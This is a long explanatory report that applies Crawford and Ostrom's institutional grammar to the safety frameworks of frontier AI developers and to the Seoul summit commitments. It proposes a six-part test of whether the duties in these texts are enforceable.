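# Coding frontier AI safety commitments with institutional grammar to judge enforceability

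## What frontier AI developers have promised

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds the most capable AI models describes how it will test them for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by December 2025. Developers have also made several joint pledges at the invitation of governments. Almost all of these texts were voluntary when the companies wrote them. Regulators and researchers have begun to rely on them anyway, though it is often unclear whether a sentence binds the company or only describes what it hopes to do. Institutional grammar, a method from political science, offers a way to tell by breaking a rule down into who must act, what they must do, how strongly they are obliged to do it, under which conditions,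 and what happens if they fail.

### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition is relative, so a model can stop counting as frontier AI without changing, because more capable models have appeared.

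A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes Anthropic's biological tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet among its examples. Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much novices benefit from access to the model. It also measured how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Such tests can easily underestimate a model. It may fail because it lacks a better prompt or the right tools, so testers try to draw out everything it can do, which the field calls elicitation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use.

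A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer says a model needs new protections. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

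Some safeguards limit what users can get out of a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists several of these, including automated filters, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the defences. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the filters.

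In an if-then commitment, a company promises that if an evaluation shows a model has reached a threshold, it will have the matching safeguard in place before going further. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, had this form. Anthropic could deploy a model that was far enough from the thresholds for the existing standard of protection to be adequate. It could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the next standard, called ASL-3, into effect and testing the model again. If a model needed the higher standard and Anthropic could not meet it at once, the company promised to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels until it could.

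OpenAI had to apply such a commitment to its Astra model in 2026. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI reported that Astra met the threshold, the first model it had judged to do so, and that it would at first open the most advanced cybersecurity uses only to a group of testers. For more than three weeks, the company could neither confirm nor rule out that Astra met the threshold. This uncertainty mattered well before release because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even while it is still in development.

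### From joint pledges to company frameworks

The joint pledges came first. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House to practices such as having outsiders test their models, protecting unreleased weights, and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images. None of the commitments depended on what capabilities a given model turned out to have.

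That link came from METR, which introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy the same year. Anthropic adopted version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. In a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit that autumn, OpenAI said it was preparing its own framework. In December, OpenAI (2023) published a first, "beta" version, which it called a living document.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 spread the practice beyond the few laboratories that had begun it. Sixteen organisations signed, and four more joined later. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and set out what they would do if they could not. In the extreme case, this includes a promise to stop, whose wording the next section examines. They also promised to assign roles and resources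 to this work and to be open about how they carried it out. Each agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. A White House accord of 2026 added another joint pledge.

The deadline is one of the few parts of the Seoul text that an outsider can check from public information. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, ten of them original Seoul signatories. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai also signed at Seoul but are not in METR's count. Some of them may have published documents that METR does not class as frontier safety policies.

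Developers have kept revising their frameworks since then. The table gives the latest known version of the main ones. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Amazon come from METR's December 2025 list, and any of those companies may have revised its framework during 2026.

| Developer | Document | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | Effective July 8, 2026 |
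| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | April 15, 2025 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | First | May 28, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0 | As of December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Not numbered in the list | As of December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Not numbered in the list | As of December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Not numbered in the list | As of December 2025 |
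| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Not numbered in the list | As of December 2025 |

Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA complete METR's twelve.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. Three months later, the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its newest models, still had the High and Critical levels and the same three categories (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), so version 2 of the framework appears to remain in force.

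Anthropic fully rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the current version differs in kind from version 2.2, described above. For each capability threshold, it lists what the company plans to do and, in a separate column, what it recommends that the whole industry do. The industry recommendations call for developers to make "a strong argument" that their systems will not cause catastrophic harm, instead of setting fixed safety levels. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, because the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead. The policy also requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals.

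### What a framework usually contains

METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks. Six companies include all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

| Element | What it covers | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new protections | 9 |
| Weight security | Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
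| Deployment mitigations | Limits on misuse of the model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building the model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often tests take place | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
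| Updates | How the company will revise the policy | 12 |

Every company has written down how it may change its framework, but a third have no condition for halting development. The frameworks also cover different dangers, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Cohere's framework covers more immediate harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

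METR's table records whether a topic is present, not whether the company has bound itself. xAI and Meta get the same mark for capability thresholds, but xAI introduces its own as thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Meta writes that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

### Plan, public notice or promise

How much that difference matters depends on what a framework is for, and companies give more than one answer.

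Developers use these documents partly for internal planning. In its August post on Astra, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as a guide for working out in advance what it would do as new capabilities emerged. Anthropic hopes its Roadmap will act as a "forcing function" that gets several teams to put effort into safety work that competes with commercial priorities. A company should revise such a plan whenever it learns something new, and drop any target that turns out to be wrong.

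A framework can also inform the public. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens by explaining that the company shares what it learns so that society can make well-informed choices about new risks. Anthropic describes the goals in its Roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" against which it will openly grade its progress. Readers can fault such a text for being vague or untrue, but a company that labels something a goal, misses it and reports the miss has done what it said it would do.

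Other passages are promises in the ordinary sense. The same Anthropic policy lists governance measures that the company says it commits to, including keeping a named officer responsible for the policy and commissioning an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year. Anthropic has also treated its policy as something it could break. Its log of revisions has an October 2024 entry listing where it fell short of "the full letter" of the first version (Anthropic, 2026). Because that version set a three-month interval for evaluations, Anthropic could identify that it had finished one round three days late. Some of its tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months.

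*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The paper concludes that the frameworks may be better understood as tools for internal iteration than as instruments of external accountability, because phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" leave outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its word. If so, calling them unenforceable is no criticism, since a framework can fairly be judged as a promise only where the company has made one. The paper also allows that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Frameworks lose marks for omitting a risk-management practice as well as for describing one loosely, so the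 total does not measure how much of a text is binding.

However, companies cannot rely entirely on the view that their frameworks are working papers. The Seoul signatories agreed to publish the frameworks to show that they had met their commitments. They also agreed to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing "their adherence to that framework". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most risk management in the field is still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions, including California and the European Union, have begun to turn parts of it into law.

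OpenAI has responded by dividing the work between two documents. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which shares a title with Microsoft's, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The two can define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic likewise keeps its compliance with California's statute in separate documents. This division separates the texts by whether a law requires them, but each text still mixes plans, notices and promises, often within a single paragraph. Each sentence therefore has to be classified separately to determine whether it obliges the company to do something and what happens if the company does not do it.

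## How institutional grammar takes a rule apart

Social scientists have often used "rule", "norm" and "strategy" loosely, and institutional grammar began as an attempt to separate them. In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), Crawford and Ostrom proposed sorting statements by the parts they contain. They use "institution" to mean an enduring pattern of behaviour that people keep up partly through shared expectations, not an organisation such as a bank or a ministry. An institutional statement is one unit of text or speech that shapes those expectations, for instance by requiring, allowing or forbidding an action. Much of Elinor Ostrom's other work concerned shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems, whose users often make and police their own arrangements. The method therefore doesn't require a rule to have government backing, so it can be used on voluntary pledges.

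### From habit to rule

Crawford and Ostrom described the grammar again in a chapter of Ostrom's *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (2005). One of their examples is a notice taped to the door of a shared microwave: "If you use the microwave, you must clean up your own mess!"

The attribute is the actor to whom a statement applies, here anyone who uses the microwave. If a statement names nobody, the coder assumes that it applies to every member of the group. The deontic is the word that makes an action required, forbidden or permitted, here "must". The aim is the action or outcome that the statement addresses, here cleaning up. People must be able to do it or not do it, since an instruction to do something impossible or unavoidable cannot guide anyone. The condition states when and where the statement applies. If there is none, the coder assumes that it applies at all times and in all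 places that the statement covers. The last part, the "or else", is the penalty for failing to comply, and the notice has none.

Even a notice this short can be coded in two ways. Crawford and Ostrom suggest treating "if you use the microwave" as part of the attribute, so that the statement applies at all times to microwave users. In *People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements*, Watkins and Westphal (2015) treat "you" as the attribute and using the microwave as a condition. The duty is the same either way, but a study that counted conditions would get a different total.

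A statement's type depends on whether it has a deontic and whether it has an "or else". The table shows the kitchen example built one part at a time.

| Wording | Parts | Type |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the microwave clean it afterwards. | Attribute, aim, condition | Strategy |
| People who use the microwave must clean it afterwards. | Attribute, deontic, aim, condition | Norm |
| People who use the microwave must clean it afterwards, or else the office manager will bar them from the kitchen for a week. | Attribute, deontic, aim, condition, or else | Rule |

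The strategy describes what colleagues do because each finds it sensible. Someone who leaves a mess surprises the others but breaks no obligation. Under the norm, the same person has done something wrong and may feel guilty or hear complaints, but only the rule specifies in advance what will happen next.

Crawford and Ostrom recognise three deontics, "must", "must not" and "may". Each can be restated in terms of the others, since forbidding an action means not permitting it, and requiring an action means not permitting its omission. They class "should" with "must", though they note that it obliges people less in everyday language. "May" is the hardest to interpret, because permission to do something amounts to a right only if another statement obliges someone else to respect it. Their example is the US Voting Rights Act of 1965, which turned a bare permission into a right by giving the federal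 government a duty to ensure that African Americans could vote. Similarly, a statement in a safety framework that outside auditors "may" inspect a model gives them no right to do so unless another statement obliges the company to let them in.

Crawford and Ostrom intended the grammar mainly for rules in use, which people know and act on. They contrast these with rules in form, which exist on paper and may affect no one. A published framework contains only rules in form. Coding it shows what a company has written, but checking whether staff follow it requires other evidence.

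### What counts as an "or else"

A statement that contains a threat counts as a rule only if it meets three requirements that Crawford and Ostrom set in the 2005 chapter. First, the people with authority over the matter must have decided the consequence collectively and in advance. In the kitchen, they might do this by a vote at a staff meeting. Second, another rule or norm must change what somebody may or must do once a breach occurs. The office manager normally may not lock a colleague out of the kitchen, but after a breach the manager may or must do so. Third, a further rule or norm must give someone the job of checking whether people comply. The person who checks may or may not be the one who punishes.

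The penalty can be mild. In one example, a senator who tries to stop a colleague from moving an amendment is called out of order or ignored, so the only penalty is that the attempt has no effect. Losing a position would also count as a penalty. A sentence can also contain the words "or else" and still be only a strategy. In game theory, a "grim trigger" is a plan to cooperate until another player cheats and then to cheat for the rest of the game. The response is severe, but the plan is a strategy if nobody has a duty to cooperate and nobody has the job of watching or punishing.

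A small game in the same chapter shows what the two supporting statements add. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives *c* if both cooperate and *d* if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 1 and the other player 0, with 1 > *c* > *d* > 0. Defecting therefore pays more whatever the other player does. A norm of cooperation changes the payoffs by adding an internal reward for obeying it, δ<sub>o</sub>, and an internal cost for breaking it, δ<sub>b</sub>. Against a cooperator, a player now does better by cooperating if

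*c* + δ<sub>o</sub> > 1 − δ<sub>b</sub>.

Pride and guilt together have to outweigh the extra 1 − *c* that a player gains by cheating. In this game, disapproval from others adds to the pressure only when a monitor has reported the cheating.

A rule adds a fine, which the defector pays only if a third player monitors and a fourth imposes the penalty. Both tasks take effort. Suppose the monitor has no sense of duty and works only for a reward, *R*, for each defector caught, while monitoring takes effort valued at *E*. If *R* is less than *E*, the monitor never looks, so the defector can ignore the fine, however large it is. A larger reward, social pressure on the monitor, a personal commitment to the task, or a penalty for neglecting it would change this.

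Ostrom's students objected that every action has consequences, so every statement might seem to have an "or else". She replied, in a passage Watkins and Westphal quote, that a rule's consequence is one that would not have occurred unless the rule was in place and enforced. Other scholars place consequences on a scale. In Schlüter and Theesfeld's version, as Watkins and Westphal describe it, strategies carry only automatic consequences (a driver on the wrong side of the road may crash), norms add emotional ones such as shame, and rules add tangible ones that other people impose. Whether damage to a company's reputation can ever be enough for an "or else" is disputed.

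The cut-off also fits some legal arrangements poorly. In *Norm Typology and the Study of Commons*, Conway applies Ostrom's scheme to the Outer Space Treaty and questions whether it fits the article that makes a state liable for damage caused by an object it launches. One likely reason for the doubt is that an "or else" punishes the breach of a duty, whereas a party can owe compensation for damage without having done anything forbidden.

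### Objects, definitions and nested statements

The original grammar had no separate component for the thing acted upon until Siddiki and colleagues added the object in 2011. In "people who use the microwave must clean it", the object is the microwave. This makes it easier to distinguish the actor who must do something from whoever or whatever the action affects. Some statements also have an indirect object. If staff must report spills to the office manager, the spills are the direct object and the manager is the indirect object.

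*Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020) made larger changes. It distinguishes regulative statements, which concern what actors must, may or must not do, from constitutive statements, which create or define something. "The kitchen warden is the person whose name is on the rota" is constitutive. It gives nobody a task, but without it a duty for the warden to inspect the microwave would apply to no one. Constitutive statements have their own set of parts, which *IG Parser* (Frantz, 2025), a paper on software for this kind of coding, illustrates with a dictionary definition of traffic lights. "Traffic lights" is the constituted entity, "are" is the constitutive function, and the description of red, amber and green lights where roads meet gives the constituting properties.

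Safety frameworks contain many such statements. For example, OpenAI describes what a model must be able to do to reach the High level in biology. This description doesn't itself require the company to do anything, but it determines when other sentences apply, so changing it can weaken a duty without changing the duty's wording.

The codebook also divides conditions into two types. An activation condition determines when a duty applies, and an execution constraint limits how the actor carries it out. In Frantz's example, drivers must stop in front of the stop line when the light is red. The red light is the activation condition, and the stop line is an execution constraint. This report calls an activation condition a "trigger."

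Activation conditions and execution constraints can be hard to tell apart from the wording. When a rule says farmers must take inventory daily, Frantz and Siddiki code "daily" as an execution constraint, because the duty always holds and the word only says how often to carry it out. They code "at the close of market each day" as an activation condition, because the market's close triggers the duty. The three-month testing interval in Anthropic's first policy is like "daily", since the duty to test was always in force. An if-then commitment depends on an event, so a company that never finds that the event has occurred never has to act.

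Statements can also nest in three ways. Two statements can be joined by "and" or "or". One can sit inside a part of another, as when a condition describes what some other actor has done. One can also supply the consequence for breaching another, which is how the codebook represents an "or else". In the codebook's example from organic farming, farmers must comply with the regulations and accept regular reviews, or else certifiers must suspend or revoke their certification, or else the US Department of Agriculture may revoke the certifier's accreditation. The certifier thus has a duty to punish and can be penalized for failing to do so. Because the last consequence uses "may", the rule does not oblige the department to act.

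### Coding a document

Frantz and Siddiki recommend reading the whole document before coding any of it, because coders will later have to fill gaps from context. The coding then takes five steps, condensed here from their longer instructions.

1. Divide the text into statements. The coder removes numbering and splits sentences that contain more than one action. "Inspectors must sign and file reports" becomes two statements, since an inspector could do one and neglect the other. A combination stays whole if splitting it would change the meaning, as with a single payment of $250 that covers both application and service fees.
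2. Classify each statement as regulative or constitutive. It helps to ask what would follow if the statement went unfulfilled. If a body, role or status would fail to come into being, the statement is constitutive. If an actor would have failed in a duty, it is regulative. Text that does neither, such as background on the science, stays in the record as context.
3. Fill in the parts. The coder turns passive sentences into active ones, which forces a decision about who acts, and takes the meaning of terms from the document's own definitions where it has them.
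4. Mark whatever is only implied. The codebook's example is a sentence under which notifications "must be sent" to farmers. The coder supplies the certifier as the sender and puts the word in square brackets, so that readers can distinguish the coder's inference from the original text.
5. Link sanctions found elsewhere. The penalty for breaching one clause may be several pages away or in another document, and the coder attaches it to the duty it supports.

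The last step can change the results of a whole study. Watkins and Westphal report that Basurto and colleagues, in the first detailed application of the grammar to legislation, classified most of the statements in two US policies as norms because they counted a sanction only where the text stated it explicitly. A coder who searched more widely might have found more rules in the same laws.

Frantz and Siddiki also ask coders to decide at the outset how far to look beyond each sentence. Their example is a clause under which the paragraphs in a section do not apply to traces of genetically modified material. Read narrowly, by itself, the clause is constitutive, because it sets the reach of other provisions. Read widely, together with the provisions it modifies, it becomes regulative, because it restricts how farm operators may use those paragraphs. Under the codebook, coders may use either approach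 if they apply it consistently. A wide reading suits judging enforceability, because exceptions and powers of amendment often appear far from the duties they weaken.

### The Seoul pledge, part by part

The stop pledge in the Seoul commitments is a good test of the procedure because it is one of the strongest promises that so many developers have made together. It comes at the end of paragraph IV in the text issued by the UK and Republic of Korea governments. No published study appears to have parsed it with the full grammar, so the coding in the table is original to this report.

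| Part | Wording | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | "organisations" | Each signatory |
| Deontic | "commit not to" | Must not |
| Aim | "develop or deploy" | Two aims, and so two statements |
| Object | "a model or system" | The frontier model or system that poses the risk (partly implied) |
| Trigger | "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds" | The signatory (implied) cannot apply mitigations that would keep the risks below its thresholds |
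| Execution constraint | "at all" | No partial development or release |
| Or else | None | None found elsewhere in the text |

How to code the deontic is the most consequential choice. In the Seoul pledge, "commit not to" counts here as "must not", because a promise is a way of taking on an obligation and, under paragraph VI, signatories will adhere to the commitments in the preceding paragraphs. A more literal coding would follow Frantz and Siddiki's example of farmers who "must commit to" organic standards, in which "must" is the deontic and "commit to" is the aim. Coded that way, the Seoul pledge would have "commit" as its aim and no deontic, so it would be a strategy, a description of companies making a promise. A coder who prefers the literal parse can keep both readings by treating the prohibition as a statement nested inside the act of committing.

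The word "or" in "develop or deploy" raises a smaller problem. After a negative, English speakers normally take "or" to rule out both actions, so the sentence contains two prohibitions with the same trigger. Splitting them matters because a company that kept training a dangerous model but didn't release it would break one pledge and keep the other. The scope of the ban on development is less clear. A company will often learn that a model is too risky only after building it, when the most it can do is stop further work. The text does not specify whether the company could still run experiments on the model, use it internally or keep the weights.

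Coding the trigger involves several choices. One is whether the pledge's opening phrase, "In the extreme", is a second condition that must also hold or only introduces the situation described in the rest of the sentence. The UK government's paraphrase in its press release on the commitments, "in the most extreme circumstances", does not settle this. The coding treats the phrase as an introduction. If it were a condition, a company could argue that its mitigations had failed but the situation was not extreme, and the text has no definition of "extreme" to counter that argument.

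"Cannot be applied" is passive, and making it active means deciding who cannot apply the mitigations. This is probably the company itself, because the previous sentence of the paragraph lets signatories continue only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. "Cannot" might mean only that no adequate safeguard exists, or it might also cover safeguards that would take too long or cost too much. The second reading makes the pledge stronger because it would apply more often. Under paragraph II, signatories should also define the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate".

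The commitments contain little that could count as an "or else." The signatories agree to explain what part outsiders play, if any, but this does not give anyone the job of checking. The commitments also provide no penalty and nobody to impose one. By Crawford and Ostrom's criteria, the stop pledge is therefore a pair of norms.

A clause in the preamble also affects the result. It allows signatories' approaches to meeting the commitments' three outcomes, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to change as the science develops, as long as they explain the changes and their reasons in public updates. This may be only a remark about the document, or it may be a permission that applies to every paragraph it names, including the one with the stop pledge. Even if the clause lets signatories change only their methods and not their promises, the pledge falls under a general outcome, that organisations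 effectively identify, assess and manage risks, and a company could claim to be meeting it by some other means.

### A six-part test of enforceability

The grammar can show that a statement has a trigger, but not whether anyone outside the company could tell when the trigger had occurred. For example, a kitchen rule might say that people who notice they have made a mess must clean it up or lose access to the kitchen. This rule has all five parts, but only the person who made the mess knows whether they noticed it.

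In this report, a rule is enforceable if someone other than the actor it binds could establish a breach and impose a consequence. The test in the table is original to this report. Its first five parts are stricter versions of the five parts of the 1995 grammar, and the sixth covers the power to amend. The last column applies the test to the Seoul pledge.

| Part | Question | The Seoul pledge |
|---|---|---|
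| A named actor | Can an outsider tell who owes the duty? | Yes. The governments published the signatories' names. |
| A mandatory deontic | Does the wording require or forbid something, without leaving the choice to the actor? | Yes, if "commit not to" means "must not". |
| An observable action | Could an outsider see whether the actor complied? | Yes for a public release, mostly no for development. |
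| A trigger others can verify | Could an outsider establish that the duty had come into force? | Not reliably. The company sets the thresholds and judges its own mitigations. |
| A consequence imposed by others | Has someone else the authority to impose a penalty settled in advance? | No. |
| A text its author cannot quietly rewrite | Would changing the duty require notice to others, or their consent? | In part. Signatories must explain changes publicly but need nobody's approval. |

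The first four parts concern whether an outsider could establish a breach. For the trigger, under the Seoul text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but this helps less than it might because the text doesn't specify who should be able to do so. The stop pledge also depends on whether adequate mitigations are available, and most of the evidence about that is inside the company.

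The test treats consequences differently from Crawford and Ostrom, who accept enforcement by a group against its own members. A company's board could decide that any manager who releases a model without approval will lose their job, and could appoint someone to check. This would be a full rule for the manager, but the company would still be enforcing its promise against itself and could choose to stop. A consequence passes the test only if someone else, such as a court, a regulator or the other party to a contract, has the power to impose it.

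The sixth part has no counterpart among the five parts of a regulative statement. A coder has to look for it in the surrounding text, usually in a clause on updates. It belongs in the test because a duty does little to constrain a company that can withdraw it before anyone invokes it. The word "quietly" makes this part easy to satisfy, since a company need only publish its changes and the reasons for them. A promise that a company can change only with someone else's consent is much more secure. The Seoul arrangement also has a gap here, because the thresholds are in each company's own documents. Raising a threshold would change when the stop pledge applies without changing the pledge's wording.

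The answers for each part are more useful than a total score because they identify which repair a clause needs. A clause that passes on the first five parts can be enforced today, even if its author may announce a change next year. If a clause fails only on consequences, an outsider can prove a breach but cannot impose any consequence for it.

A pledge with a low result can still have influence. Watkins and Westphal used the grammar to study ecological restoration around Chicago, interviewing 76 people and observing more than 50 meetings and workdays. They found that norms were common and particularly meaningful in guiding what people did. Norms could matter in AI companies too, but the test is whether an outsider could do anything if those norms failed.

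### Obligation, precision and delegation

International relations scholars have a well-known alternative for treaties and declarations, which also range from binding law to statements of hope. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes how law-like an arrangement is along three dimensions. Obligation means that actors are legally bound, so their behaviour can be scrutinised under the general rules and procedures of law. Precision means that the rules define unambiguously what they require, authorise or forbid. Delegation means that third parties have authority to implement, interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

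Their examples show that the dimensions can vary independently. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances is binding and precise but delegates little authority. Its predecessor, the 1985 Vienna Convention, was also binding, but most of its commitments were worded in general terms or even as exhortations. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was moderately precise but explicitly not legally binding.

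The two schemes overlap but don't match exactly. A mandatory deontic resembles obligation, but it is a feature of wording, and a company can write "must" in a document with no legal force. An observable action and a verifiable trigger both benefit from precision, but they also require access to evidence. A threshold can be exact and still depend on test results that only the company has seen. A consequence imposed by others usually involves delegation, though a third party might have authority to interpret a rule but not to punish anyone. Abbott and colleagues don't define law by coercive enforcement, because virtually no international institution would meet that standard. They also leave compliance out of their definition, so that researchers can ask whether more law-like arrangements increase compliance. The six-part test likewise describes what a text makes possible, not how companies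 behave.

As interpreted here, the Seoul pledge is low on obligation, because its text describes the commitments as voluntary, and low on delegation, because nobody outside the companies has authority to apply them. Its precision is mixed. These ratings place it near the bottom of the scheme, close to the Helsinki Final Act.

The older framework also shows how a checklist can misjudge a vague rule. Abbott and colleagues say that combining imprecise rules with strong delegation is a common and effective response to uncertainty, even in domestic law. Their main example is the US Sherman Antitrust Act. Another is the original competition law of the European Economic Community, which was mostly vague until courts and officials gradually built a detailed body of law from it. A coder who saw only the early texts could have marked them down for unclear actions and triggers. Yet they were enforceable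 from the start because someone had the authority to decide what they meant. A vague safety duty could also be enforceable if a regulator or court had the power to interpret it and obtain the company's evidence. Without such a body, even a company with exact thresholds can be the only judge of whether it has crossed them.

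## Who must do what, and how firmly

The duties in a safety framework can fall only on the company that wrote it, but companies describe the actor in several ways, and some of them make it hard for an outsider to find out who took a decision, or whether anyone did. The action and the deontic can also be misleading, because a company can promise firmly to do something trivial or merely reserve the option of doing something drastic. The codings below are original to this report, except those credited to a published study.

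### Naming the actor

Many statements in these documents begin with "we". For example, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) says that when a model reaches an "alert threshold", a kind of early warning, "we will assess" how close it is to the capability threshold itself. This wording satisfies the first part of the six-part test, because an outsider only needs to know which organisation has the duty. But it doesn't identify anyone inside the company, so if the assessment never happens, no particular employee has failed to carry it out.

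Commitments written in the passive voice omit even the "we". Google DeepMind writes that "material updates to a safety case will be submitted" to an internal reviewer. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risks are acceptably low.) Restoring the actor gives "[Google DeepMind] will submit material updates". The omission matters little here because only the company could submit them, but it matters more when the missing actor is the one who judges whether something is necessary or acceptable.

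A company can also give a duty to an officer. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail. In the version they scored, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions and ensuring the policy had enough resources. The researchers still could not tell whether the officer mainly made decisions or checked those made by others.

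Role titles are a poor guide to duties. Oliveira, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Governance in Practice*, used a light version of institutional grammar to compare roles in open-source software projects. They searched 8,000 popular repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub and found 54 governance files with usable content. For each role, they recorded its scope, its powers, its duties, and how people gain or lose it. They marked any of these that a file did not mention as absent, rather than inferring them. The same title often carried different responsibilities in different projects, and "owner", "project lead" and "core developers" sometimes meant almost the same job.

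A coder who recorded only job titles would treat Microsoft and G42 alike, because both have a Chief Responsible AI Officer. At G42, the officer sits on a Frontier AI Governance Board with the general counsel and the heads of responsible AI and technology risk. Stelling and colleagues found no clear definition of what the officer does at Microsoft.

Google DeepMind named its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025). In version 3.0 (September 2025), it replaced them with an unnamed body, "the appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score for advice and challenge as a result. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers change their frameworks, Zhu (2026) uses the replacement as a model case of a weakened commitment.

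Naming the three councils committed Google DeepMind to less than it seemed to, because the company joined them with "and/or", so a reader could not tell which of them would decide a given case. In the post announcing version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) had already left the review of safety cases to an unnamed "appropriate corporate governance body".

Still, the loss matters because the unnamed function must approve some releases. Once a model has reached one of the company's critical thresholds for misuse, external deployments "take place only after" the function has judged the safety case adequate (in version 3.0) or the remaining risk acceptable (in version 3.1). In active form, Google DeepMind must not release the model until someone has approved it. That is still a strongly worded duty on the company. But if the council were named, a journalist or regulator could ask whether it had met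 and what it had decided. "Appropriate governance function" could mean any committee, or a single manager, that the company pointed to afterwards.

Version 3.1 has a new section on governance, in which Google DeepMind describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" but names no specific body. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the section "thin". This doesn't prove that internal oversight has weakened, because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, a company might strengthen its processes while simplifying its public documents.

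### OpenAI's leadership, advisers and board

OpenAI identifies its decision-makers much more clearly. Its Preparedness Framework defines "OpenAI Leadership" as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different functions, recommends safeguards. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of directors. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, quote the main clauses that govern all three. The table shows these clauses coded with the grammar.

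| Actor | Subject of the clause | Operative words | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Choosing the advisory group's members and chair | "are appointed by" | Constitutive: fills the role and gives Leadership the power to do so |
| Leadership | Providing resources for the framework | "is responsible for" | Must, with no minimum |
| Leadership | Responding to the group's recommendations | "can approve or reject" | May |
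| Leadership | Deciding without the group | "can also make decisions" | May, with no condition |
| Advisory group | Reviewing the report on a model's capabilities and choosing next steps | "reviews", "decides" | Must (implied) |
| Advisory group | Keeping its recommendations targeted and non-disruptive | "will strive to" | Must try |
| Board committee | Seeing how the process works | "will be given visibility" | Must, owed by Leadership (implied) |
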